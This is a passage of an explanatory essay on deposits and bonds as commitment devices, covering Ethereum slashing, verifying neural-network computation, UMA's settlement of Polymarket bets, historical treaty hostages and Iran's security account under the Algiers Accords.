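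**If messages may be delayed indefinitely**, dishonest validators with a third of the stake can escape slashing, even if every honest validator is online. Suppose two honest groups of 300 validators can't reach each other, but a dishonest group of 300 can reach both. The dishonest group votes for one record with the first group and a different record with the second, so each record gets 600 votes. By the time the honest groups can compare records, the dishonest validators may have sold their stake.

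**If honest validators are online and messages arrive within a known time**, slashing can work against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues construct a system with three rounds of voting instead of the usual two, so that evidence reaches honest validators before the culprits can withdraw their stake. The honest validators then agree on a new starting point for the record, with the culprits' stake removed. The known time can be days or weeks, long enough for people to communicate by other means.

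These results support two features of Ethereum. Slow withdrawals keep the stake open to slashing while people communicate, and the inactivity leak gives validators a reason to stay online. Designers can also change the two-thirds limit. A system that required 80 per cent of the votes could punish attackers with up to 80 per cent of the stake, but validators with just over 20 per cent could then stop the system by not voting.

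Slashing also makes validators harder to bribe. Without it, even a small bribe may tempt a validator, because any loss in the value of its stake from a successful attack would occur whether or not it took part. With slashing, a validator that joins a failed attack loses its own stake. *STAKESURE* (2024) therefore puts the cost of bribing enough validators at a third of the total stake or more.

A falling price can still help an attacker who has bet on it. Suppose an attacker with a third of a $100 billion stake also sells the same amount of ETH short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If the attack cuts the price by 80 per cent, the short sale earns about $26.7 billion, so the attacker who forfeits the stake loses $6.7 billion overall instead of $33 billion. Few attackers could arrange a trade of that size unnoticed, but smaller trades would also offset part of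 the loss.

### A majority that won't punish itself

Ethereum takes a deposit only after validators include the evidence in a final block. A large enough group can refuse to do so. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe how its members could find each other without risk:

1. Validators register with a smart contract that they are willing to attack. This isn't a conflicting vote, so they can't lose their stake for it.
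2. If too few have registered by a deadline, nothing happens.
3. If enough have registered, they finalise two conflicting blocks, keep the evidence out of the record and withdraw their stakes.

The group must be able to finalise blocks and exclude transactions without help, which in Ethereum would take about two thirds of the stake. In the model, joining is then worthwhile for any positive gain, however small compared with the stake. Rewards for informers don't necessarily break up the group, because members can post deposits with each other that they forfeit if anyone in the group is slashed. If each deposit is at least as large as the reward for reporting, members gain nothing by informing.

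Chung and Liu-Zhang present this as an idealised construction, not a practical attack. Their model leaves out any fall in the token's price and the usual response, in which users abandon the dishonest majority. Honest validators would start a new branch of the record that included the evidence, and users would choose which branch to follow. Buterin and Griffith expected the market to favour the honest minority. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that this "social slashing" may be the only effective response to such an attack.

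Users, exchanges and software developers, rather than a program, would then have to agree on what happened and act before the attackers withdrew their money. Helius describes the same approach on Solana, another large blockchain, which has always relied on it and has never slashed a validator. Coordination is slow and can begin only after the damage is done. A new branch can delete the attackers' stake, but it can't recover goods or dollars they have already obtained elsewhere.

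### One stake pledged to several services

EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, lets validators "restake" ETH, which means pledging ETH they have already staked on Ethereum to other services. Each service can set its own rules for slashing. The deposit earns more, but its owner can't lose the same ETH twice. Sigma Prime's *Unraveling a Curious Edge Case in EigenLayer's Slashing Accounting* gives an example where a service and Ethereum both slash the same 8 of a validator's 32 ETH, which leaves less for each to collect than if it had slashed alone.

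Restaking can also make a deposit look more adequate than it is. Suppose a validator pledges the same 32 ETH to four services and could gain 10 ETH by cheating any one of them. The deposit is more than three times the gain from cheating one service. But if the validator cheats all four at once, it gains 40 ETH and loses at most 32. Setting a safe deposit for one service therefore requires knowing what the validator could gain by cheating the others.

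## Bonded claims about neural networks and about events in the world

An Arbitrum contract can rerun a disputed instruction, and on Ethereum two contradictory signatures are enough to prove an offence. Many other claims are harder to judge. Two computers can correctly run the same neural network on the same input and get slightly different results, and no program can calculate whether two governments have signed an agreement. People have put bonds behind both kinds of claim, but the methods for settling disputes about them are slower, less exact or easier to corrupt.

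### Narrowing a training run to one operation

A neural network applies a long series of arithmetic operations, called operators, to large grids of numbers. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, over many steps. Inference uses the finished network to produce an answer. Both need expensive chips, which customers often rent. A dishonest provider could save money by stopping training early or substituting a smaller network.

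Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, propose giving the same job to two or more providers and calling in a referee only if the results differ. The dispute works like Arbitrum's halving game, but with bigger pieces. Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps:

1. During training, each provider saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and other settings) every 400 steps. The providers send the referee fingerprints of their 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
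2. They rerun those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 steps and save every one. They now disagree about a single step, and each has repeated about 5 per cent of the job.
3. Each provider sends a fingerprint for every operator in that step, and the referee again finds the first difference.
4. If they disagree about which operation to do or what numbers go into it, the referee checks the customer's instructions and the earlier fingerprints. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operator.

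The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that running the whole model would take, so the customer can often act as referee. An Ethereum contract can't easily do so, because Ethereum has no built-in support for the arithmetic that neural networks use. The method finds the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them lie, the referee accepts a false result. Arun and colleagues leave payments and penalties to later work, and suggest Arbitrum's BoLD as a model.

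### Why honest chips disagree

Computers round after almost every operation on fractions, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and different chips split them differently. These chips keep far more than three digits, so the differences are tiny, but a fingerprint changes completely if even one digit of the data changes.

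If bonds depended on matching fingerprints, an honest provider could lose its deposit for owning the wrong chip. The rate of false forfeitures, f, could then approach the rate at which cheats forfeit, p, and no deposit would work.

One remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. Gensyn's library of reproducible operators, RepOps, does this for the most common operation, multiplying two grids of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum. The chip can work on many entries at once, but it has to add the terms within each one in a fixed sequence. This leaves some of its processors idle. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time on Nvidia chips:

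| Model | Chip | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two providers fine-tuning the largest of these models would together use about 4.5 times as much chip time as one ordinary run. By comparison, Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run. But RepOps worked on only one graphics chip at a time, and only with 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models on many chips and commonly use shorter numbers, so the library could not yet be used to settle a dispute about such a run.

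Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a method that Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024. In that method, the provider calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded the cases that could round either way, so that a checker can round them the same way. This slows training by only 20 to 40 per cent, but it produces 18 megabytes of records for each training step of a model with 1.5 billion weights.

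### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing results from different chips to differ within limits. The paper contrasts this with earlier designs such as opML, a 2024 protocol for machine learning on blockchains, which also narrows disputes to part of a network but often needs the results of repeated runs to match exactly.

In TAO, the owner of a model first runs it on several kinds of chip and records how far the results differ at each operator. The tolerance is three times the largest difference. A provider then runs a customer's job on any chip and posts a fingerprint of the result. A checker who reruns the job and finds a difference above the tolerance can open a dispute. In tests, 11 to 13 rounds of halving narrowed a dispute to one operator.

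The last step has two possible tests. In the first, the provider may have to prove that its output lies within a limit calculated from the rules of rounding. This requires no trust in anyone, but for language models the calculated limits are 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerances. If the output passes, the checker can ask a committee to rerun the operator and vote on whether the output meets the measured tolerance. TAO assumes that most of the committee is honest.

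Honest providers lose little speed under TAO, whose required settings slowed Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, by 0.3 per cent. A dispute required the checker to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as one full run of the model.

Yao and colleagues also measured the rates of false disputes and missed cheating. The measured tolerances led to no disputes in 1,000 honest runs. To test for missed cheating, the researchers tried to change the network's answer by spreading tiny errors through a calculation without exceeding the limits. All 1,250 attempts on each model failed against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4 per cent of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the calculated limits.

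Those calculated limits rest on a statistical assumption and allow for at least 99.93 per cent of rounding errors. Yao and colleagues also tried limits wide enough for the worst possible rounding error, which removed the small remaining risk of punishing an honest provider. These wider limits made cheating far easier, and up to 59 per cent of attacks on BERT-large, an older language model, succeeded.

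TAO's minimum penalty follows the formula for irreversible gains, where G is the money the provider saves on computing. Suppose a provider saves $0.80 on a job by running a smaller model, checkers or random audits examine one job in 20, and the test misses one cheat in 1,000. If the test never produces a false alarm against an honest provider, the penalty has to be above $16. No false alarms in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which would raise the penalty to $17. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, no penalty would work. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new chips or software could push honest results outside the tolerances until the owner remeasured those tolerances.

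The calculation covers a provider who wants to save on computing, but not one who takes a bribe to change a particular answer. Yao and colleagues argue that such tampering would cost far more than the provider's fee. However, an applicant for a large loan might pay more than that to change a network's decision.

### Runs that nobody declared

Fraud proofs for machine learning refute false claims about declared runs. In Verde, the customer specifies the network, its starting weights, the data and the settings before the work begins. In TAO, the owner publishes fingerprints of the weights and of the sequence of operators. A successful challenge shows that the posted result does not follow from the declared program and inputs, but it gives no information about undeclared runs.

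Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips. It declares a training run on 6,000 of them, reports every step truthfully, and secretly trains another model on the other 4,000. A checker who repeated the whole declared run would find nothing wrong, so the company would get its bond back.

The company could also post a bond on the statement that it ran nothing else. That statement would be false, but recomputing the declared run could not refute it. Nor would there be a second signed message contradicting it, as there is when an Ethereum validator votes twice. Refuting it would require evidence from outside the computation, such as electricity records, an inspection or an employee's testimony, and a referee would have to decide whether to believe that evidence.

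### How UMA settles bets

The largest experiment with bonded claims about outside events is in betting. Polymarket is a website where people buy shares in predictions. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 9 cents implies a probability of about 9 per cent. To decide what happened, Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain protocol with an "optimistic oracle". As in an optimistic rollup, a bonded answer stands unless somebody disputes it in time. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe the process:

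1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond and dispute the answer. If nobody does so during the waiting period, the answer is final.
3. After a dispute, people who have staked UMA's token vote on the answer, with votes in proportion to their stakes. An answer needs 65 per cent to win.
4. Polymarket pays the holders of the winning shares, and whoever backed the losing answer in the dispute forfeits the $750.

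The waiting period lasts between two hours and two days, and a vote takes another two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Voters submit concealed votes and reveal them later. UMA then slashes those who voted for a losing answer.

UMA has no independent record of the truth. It treats the winning answer as correct, so honest voters lose tokens if a false answer wins. The scheme relies on each voter expecting the others to choose the true answer, since that is the obvious one to agree on. A voter who expects a false answer to win does better by voting for it.

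### The minerals market of March 2025

Polymarket's customers traded about $7 million of shares in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of "Yes" rose from 9 cents to $1, although the two countries had reached no agreement. Someone had proposed "Yes" too early, someone else had disputed the proposal, and UMA's voters had upheld it.

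Suspicion fell on large holders of UMA's token. Wu Blockchain reported, according to ForkLog, that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25 per cent of the votes, through three accounts. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* named the account BornTooLate.eth, which held 1.3 million tokens bought for more than $2 million. By Wu Blockchain's figures there were about 20 million votes in all, so that account would have had about 6.5 per cent.

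Neither share is close to 65 per cent. Even if one person controlled a quarter of the votes, people with at least another 40 per cent must also have voted "Yes". They may have been accomplices, misread the question, or followed the side they expected to win. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, an unsigned article, reports one user's claim that Polymarket did not explain how it interpreted the question until after the vote.

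The known winnings were also a weak motive for buying the result. CoinDesk put the largest winner's profit at about $55,000 and the largest loss at about $73,000. Someone could have spread a bigger position over many accounts, but nobody seems to have shown that this happened. The case is good evidence that UMA can settle a bet wrongly, but weaker evidence that someone bought the result for profit.

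By the formula for reversible gains, the $750 bond deters someone who stands to win $55,000 only if false proposals fail more than 98.6 per cent of the time, so nearly all the protection has to come from the voters.

Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). It admitted that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. But it refused refunds, saying that this was not a "market failure", as Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. In an earlier case, nearly all of UMA's voters had decided that Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in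 a cryptocurrency called DJT. Polymarket declared that the voters were wrong, according to CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol*.

CoinGape's *Polymarket and UMA to Strengthen Monitoring Systems After ‘Ukraine Rare Earth’ Incident* reported that after the minerals dispute, Polymarket promised clearer rules and said it would work with UMA on monitoring and quicker clarifications. A clarification is a note that Polymarket adds when events raise a question the original rules didn't cover. UMA's *What are prediction market clarifications* argues that these notes help voters settle on the same answer. They don't bind the voters, who went against one in the minerals case.

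In August 2025 UMA also began accepting proposals for Polymarket's questions only from approved addresses, though anyone could still dispute them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, mentions this kind of arrangement as an option. Restricting who can propose should reduce careless proposals, but it does not protect against a bad vote.

### What it costs to buy a ruling

Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, gives a general limit for any referee that decides by vote. An attacker can buy enough votes to win or bribe the people who already have them. A ruling is therefore safe only if it is worth less than the cheaper of the two:

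C* = min(C<sub>stake</sub>, C<sub>bribe</sub>).

Accord is a design for courts on the Solana blockchain. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked tokens, and each appeal brings in a larger jury, of 3, 7, 15 and finally 31. In Schuh's example, a freelancer and a client dispute $2,000. A juror earns a fee of about $5 but loses 200 units of stake, taken here as dollars, if they vote against the final ruling. A briber must offer at least $205 to each juror needed for a majority, and must win again after every appeal.

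| Appeals by the losing party | Jurors to bribe | Minimum total bribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $410 |
| 1 | 6 | $1,230 |
| 2 | 14 | $2,870 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,150 |

Bribery costs more than the $2,000 in dispute only if the victim is prepared to appeal twice. The victim would have to put up $75 for the first appeal and $155 for the second, and would get part of that money back. But the attacker could also pay the victim not to appeal.

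A conditional bribe can be even cheaper. The attacker promises to compensate everyone who votes for the false answer, and to add a little extra, but only if that answer loses. Each juror is then better off voting for it whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. The jurors must believe the attacker would pay, so the attacker needs to have the money even if it never spends it. Schuh's defences are larger juries on appeal and the likely collapse in the value of the tokens an attacker must hold.

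The cost of buying 65 per cent of UMA's vote can be estimated in the same way. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, an attacker would have needed 13 million. At roughly $1.54 each, the price implied by BornTooLate.eth's holding, these would have cost $20 million, assuming the attacker bought them from existing voters without driving up the price. If it bought tokens that weren't voting, the existing 20 million votes could all have been cast against it, so it would have needed about 37 million tokens, at a cost of $57 million.

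Either sum is far more than anyone could have won on the minerals deal, but an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If the price had fallen by a fifth, 13 million tokens would have lost only $4 million in value.

People who already hold tokens can vote without buying any. The *SoK* survey found that the five largest UMA wallets had 45.6 per cent of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65 per cent. A briber would need to persuade the owners of 13 wallets at most, and they may number fewer than 13, since one person can own several wallets. The owners could also place bets themselves before voting.

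Liu and colleagues checked whether UMA's stake had been large enough for the bets it secured. They took open interest, the total value of unsettled shares, as the most that an attacker could gain (π). If α is the share of votes needed to win, the stake behind a vote has to be worth at least π/α. With α at 65%, a market with $65 million of open interest would need $100 million of stake. Of about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets, 24 needed more than all the stake available to vote, which means that the most an attacker could gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

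This measure exaggerates the gain, because an attacker is unlikely to own every share on one side. It also exaggerates the penalty, because UMA doesn't slash voters who win with a false answer.

### The case for token voting

UMA's defenders can point out that very few answers reach a vote. Other users dispute only about 1.5 per cent of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes held before June 2026. In 54 per cent, voters decided that the proposal had come too early, which usually suggests impatience rather than fraud. A cheap system that handles the other 98.5 per cent of answers without a vote is useful even if it occasionally fails.

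The rarity of disputes shows that most questions are easy. It is much weaker evidence of how voters would resolve a valuable question in which they have money at stake, which is the kind an attacker would choose.

The other defence is that the token would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a ruling would always cost more than it could earn. The risk of losing value gives large holders a reason to be honest, but the loss falls on all holders, including those who voted truthfully. Suppose a false ruling wipes $10 million off the value of all tokens. Someone with 25 per cent of them loses $2.5 million, while someone with 1 per cent loses $100,000 and would still profit from a bet that pays $150,000. As Liu and colleagues note, the loss doesn't depend on the size of the bet, and none of it goes to the people who were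 cheated. A lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a second stage. After the vote, anyone could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to examine the result. The result would stand, but the reviewer could slash the stake of voters who had supported a false answer and use it to compensate the losers. In simulations with past Polymarket data, persuading enough voters to check the evidence cost less than $500 (less than one forfeited bond) in 99 per cent of the markets that had enough stake, even when checking was expensive.

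The proof that cheating never pays assumes that somebody appeals every false ruling and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer took bribes, cheating could pay again, so the scheme needs at least one reviewer whom people trust for reasons other than a deposit.

The proof also assumes that every question has a right answer. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a Polymarket market of that size stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement with Iran might not count as the "permanent" peace that the rules required. Other traders disagreed about whether a sale of bitcoin counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterwards. Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit in July alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets was open to manipulation. Polymarket still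 used proposals and disputes in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* described a market in which users had challenged two "Yes" answers.

A larger stake wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity of the word "permanent", because honest voters could disagree about what it meant. Slashing the minority would punish them for interpreting it differently. Liu and colleagues recommend reducing such ambiguity before settlement through clearer wording, named sources of evidence, cut-off times, rules for borderline cases and timely clarifications.

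## Hostages under treaties and Iran's security account

Long before people staked tokens, rulers often gave hostages to back promises that no court would enforce. A hostage given under a treaty serves as a bond. The giver gets the hostage back by keeping the treaty, and the holder may keep or harm the hostage if the giver breaks it.

### Two princes for Burgundy

In February 1525 the army of Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, captured King Francis I of France in battle at Pavia. To gain his release, Francis signed the Treaty of Madrid in January 1526, promising to give up Burgundy and his claims in northern Italy and Artois. He insisted that he could deliver Burgundy only after he got home, so Charles had to release him first and wanted hostages until Burgundy was delivered. The treaty let the French choose between sending the king's two eldest sons and sending the eldest with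 twelve leading nobles. Louise of Savoy, who was governing France in her son's absence, sent the two boys so that the nobles, who were military commanders, stayed in France.

On 17 March Francis crossed the river Bidasoa into France while his sons crossed into Spain. The elder was eight and the younger, Henry, was six. Francis then kept Burgundy, arguing that a promise made in prison did not bind him. By the end of May he had joined the League of Cognac, an alliance against Charles. He also broke his oath to return to captivity if he failed to carry out the treaty.

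Charles sent away the boys' French attendants and confined the boys more harshly, but he did not kill them. They stayed in Spain for more than four years. The Treaty of Cambrai of 1529 replaced the surrender of Burgundy with a ransom of two million gold écus, and the princes came home in July 1530.

Charles had little reason to kill Francis's sons, since their deaths would have brought him neither Burgundy nor a ransom. Francis may well have valued their lives above a province, but the penalty he actually faced was a few years of their captivity and whatever sum Charles would accept to end it. He evidently thought Burgundy was worth more. Everyone could see who governed Burgundy, so proof was not the difficulty. The deposit was too small, given what both kings expected Charles to do with it.

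### Two peers for Cape Breton

The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, which ended the War of the Austrian Succession in October 1748, required Britain to return Cape Breton, an island off Canada, to France. New England troops had captured its fortress, Louisbourg, from the French three years earlier. In return, France would withdraw from the Low Countries. Orders and news had to cross the Atlantic, so the French could complete their withdrawal long before anyone in Paris heard that the British had left Louisbourg. Britain therefore agreed to send France two people of rank, who would stay until France had definite news of the handover.

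The Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart went to Paris as hostages, which many people in Britain found humiliating. The British governor handed over Louisbourg in July 1749, and France let the two men go.

This deposit worked in the sense that Britain kept the treaty and got its peers back, but that is weak evidence that the hostages made the difference. The British government can hardly have valued two noblemen living comfortably in Paris as much as an Atlantic fortress, and it also wanted the peace to last. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) distinguishes between hostages that bind and hostages that signal. A government secretly planning to keep Louisbourg would have been more reluctant to leave an earl in Paris, so France could infer something about British intentions from his being sent, even if the prospect of losing him would not have changed them.

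### How a hostage makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling brought hostages into modern strategy in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) begins with the "right" to be sued, which company law gives to corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract if it couldn't be punished for breaking its promises.

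Schelling's most extreme example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to go to the police, but once free would have no reason to keep that promise. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. Where no court will enforce an agreement, he recommends studying criminals and ancient rulers, who exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and met in public places where neither side could safely massacre the other.

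Raub puts the idea into a small game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then either honours the trust and receives R or abuses it and receives a larger payoff, T. Without a hostage, the second player would abuse the trust, so the first refuses to deal and both miss a worthwhile exchange. Now suppose the second player can first post a hostage worth K to itself, which it loses only by abusing the trust. It will honour the trust if

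K > T − R.

T − R is the gain from cheating, so this is the earlier deposit formula for an irreversible gain when detection is certain and nobody forfeits by mistake. The second player also posts the hostage willingly, because it makes the exchange possible.

As Raub notes, the simple game implausibly predicts that an honest player would post a hostage of any value, because it would never lose it. Employers who pay for training sometimes make workers repay part of the cost if they leave early, but they don't ask for enormous sums. In practice, posting a hostage has costs, and things can go wrong through nobody's fault. For example, an employee who falls ill can leave the employer as badly off as one who quits.

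Schelling was more worried that the holder can't tell what a hostage is worth to the giver. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. Friedman gives a medieval case in *The Hostage Problem*. John Marshal, an English baron, handed his second son, William, to King Stephen to guarantee an agreement, then used the time he had gained to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it, and William survived. Friedman thinks the arrangement failed because Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father.

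Stephen's second mistake was to assume that he would carry out the threat. Even a much-loved hostage deters little if the giver expects the holder to be merciful.

Schelling saw the nuclear standoff of his time as a huge exchange of hostages. Each side could destroy the other's population, so neither needed to move anyone across a border. He also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He had no doubt this would rule out an American attack, but he was not sure the Russians would be convinced, or that Russian children in America would restrain the Soviet government equally well.

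Another of his suggestions reduces the need for a hostage. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, whoever pays second may cheat. If they split the million into many small payments, neither can gain more than one instalment by cheating. Charles V instead released Francis in exchange for a promise to hand over a whole province later.

### Precious to the giver, worthless to the holder

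The economist Oliver Williamson studied hostages as a way for companies to support contracts that courts enforce badly. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) argues that the best hostage is precious to the giver and worthless to the holder, because a holder who values the hostage may invent a breach to keep it. A king who loves two daughters equally should therefore send the one his rival is less likely to want.

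Raub describes both sorts in employment. A worker who buys a house near a new employer would lose money and friends by moving away, but the employer gains nothing from that loss. A worker who signs a contract to repay training costs must compensate the employer if he or she leaves. This may make the employer more willing to train people, but it also gives an unscrupulous employer a reason to push the worker out. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, extends the hostage model to trade in which both sides make commitments.

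Burning a bond makes it worthless to the holder. Suppose the holder also judges whether a breach has occurred, and receives a share h of the deposit, D, when it finds one. If the agreement is worth B to the holder, inventing a breach doesn't pay as long as

hD ≤ B.

Suppose an agreement is worth $6 billion to the holder of a deposit, and the giver could gain $10 billion by cheating and would keep that gain. If a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of forfeiting the deposit and an honest party has a 1 per cent chance, the deposit has to be at least $11.2 billion to deter cheating. If the holder keeps all of a forfeited deposit, a false accusation earns it $5.2 billion more than the agreement does. Removing that temptation means giving the holder no more than about 53 per cent of the deposit, and burning the rest or sending it where the holder gets no benefit. The same arithmetic applies when treaty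 members vote on whether a fellow member forfeits its deposit and then share the proceeds.

An employer who holds a worker's bond faces the same temptation. Arbitrum keeps its reward for defenders small for a different reason, which is to stop attackers from profiting by taking both sides of a dispute.

If a hostage is worthless to the holder, the holder gains nothing by punishing the giver and may not bother, especially if punishment is unpleasant or would leave the holder worse off. Stephen, for example, would have gained nothing by killing William. A ransom gives the holder a reason to follow through, but it also gives both sides a reason to bargain, as Charles and Francis did when they agreed to exchange two princes for two million écus.

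Schelling saw a similar weakness in promises backed by a payment to someone else. Suppose the buyer of a house bets $5,000 with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and everyone involved can agree to this because the $5,000 would only have moved from one person to another. Burning the money would be a loss to the whole group, but until it burns they could still do better by dividing it among themselves. A smart contract that destroys a bond as soon as it receives proof leaves no time to negotiate such a deal, while a government holding a deposit for another government can take as long as it likes.

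### A billion dollars for American claimants

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. These hostages were captives, unlike treaty hostages, whom their own governments offered as pledges. Algeria mediated a settlement, the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981. Neither side trusted the other enough to act first, so the United States moved nearly $8 billion into an escrow account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The bank could release the money once Algeria confirmed that the 52 remaining Americans had left Iran. Much of it repaid loans from American and other banks, and Iran received almost $3 billion.

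That exchange took a day. The accords also had to deal with thousands of claims by American companies and citizens against Iran for unpaid bills, broken contracts and seized property. These claims would take years to decide. Iran wanted its money back, and the claimants wanted to be sure of payment if they won.

The answer was a security account, funded as American banks transferred further Iranian deposits during 1981. Half of each transfer went to Iran and half to the account, until the account held $1 billion. If the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level promptly. This duty would last until the president of a new tribunal certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. Iran would then receive the remaining balance.

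The N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Payment worked as follows:

1. An American claimant took a case against Iran to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six normally chose the other three.
2. If the claimant won or the parties settled, the tribunal issued an award and its president notified Algeria's central bank.
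3. Algeria's central bank instructed the Settlement Bank to pay the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
4. The Federal Reserve Bank paid the claimant, after deducting a fee of up to 1.5 per cent for the US government.

No individual payment required Iran's consent, and the United States could not take money without an award. The account worked much like a bond in a smart contract, except that people carried out each instruction. The arrangement also separated the jobs that Charles V had combined. The claimant made the accusation, the tribunal judged it and the banks held the money.

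Iran paid American claimants more than $2.5 billion. The account started with $1 billion, so it could pay out this much only because Iran repeatedly topped it up. In 1990 the two governments settled the outstanding small claims, each for less than $250,000, with a single payment of $105 million. That year the oil company Amoco also settled its claim for $600 million, more than the account's floor.

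Iran lost only what it owed, so the security account was closer to a guarantee of payment than to a bond that punishes a breach. It would not have deterred someone who expected to gain more from breaking a contract than the tribunal would award in damages. The account solved what Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, because claimants no longer had to find Iranian assets and persuade a court to seize them.

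Iran's security account paid awards to Americans, but no equivalent account existed for awards against them, so an Iranian party that won had to ask ordinary courts to enforce the award. When American courts refused to enforce one against the manufacturer Avco, Iran brought a case against the United States. In 1998 the tribunal ordered the US government to pay about $5 million.

### The tribunal rules that Iran has stopped paying in

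Iran first refilled the security account with the interest the account had earned, which was kept separately, and later with proceeds from oil. The United States had banned most imports from Iran in 1987, but it licensed some purchases of Iranian oil on condition that the money went into the security account. Each time Iran met its obligation with oil money, it therefore got a sale it could not otherwise have made.

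Iran made its last such deposit in October 1992. In November the balance fell below $500 million, and Iran didn't restore it. By 1996 the account held about $200 million.

The United States took the matter to the tribunal in September 1993, as Case A/28. Iran argued that it didn't need to keep the full $500 million in the account because the balance was enough to cover the remaining claims. This made some economic sense, since most of the large American claims were over. But the accords required Iran to maintain the full amount until the tribunal's president certified that it had satisfied every award, and the president had not yet done so.

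In December 2000, more than seven years after the United States filed the case, the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. It said it expected Iran to comply, but set no deadline or penalty. American claimants had still been paid their awards from the money already in the account, though an award as large as Amoco's settlement would have exhausted it.

The original $1 billion was a deposit, because Iran had lost control of it before any claimant won. Iran's duty to replenish the account was only a promise, because Iran lost none of the remaining $200 million by refusing to add $300 million, and the tribunal could take money from the account only to pay awards. The parties could have strengthened the duty by starting with a larger balance, or by agreeing that Iran would forfeit some of the remaining money if it missed a payment. They could also have tied each top-up to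 something Iran wanted, as the oil licences did for a time.

Iran could accept a billion-dollar deposit more easily because the United States already had the money and the agreement unfroze several times as much. A government with free use of its assets would have had to send the first billion abroad voluntarily, which is a much harder decision.

### Reserves in another government's reach

Russia's central bank, like most others, kept part of its reserves in foreign currencies and securities, and had to hold much of them abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the other members of the G7 froze about €300 billion of Russian assets, according to Kommersant's *Echos: ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). Most of these assets are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear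 had €204 billion of Russian assets on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

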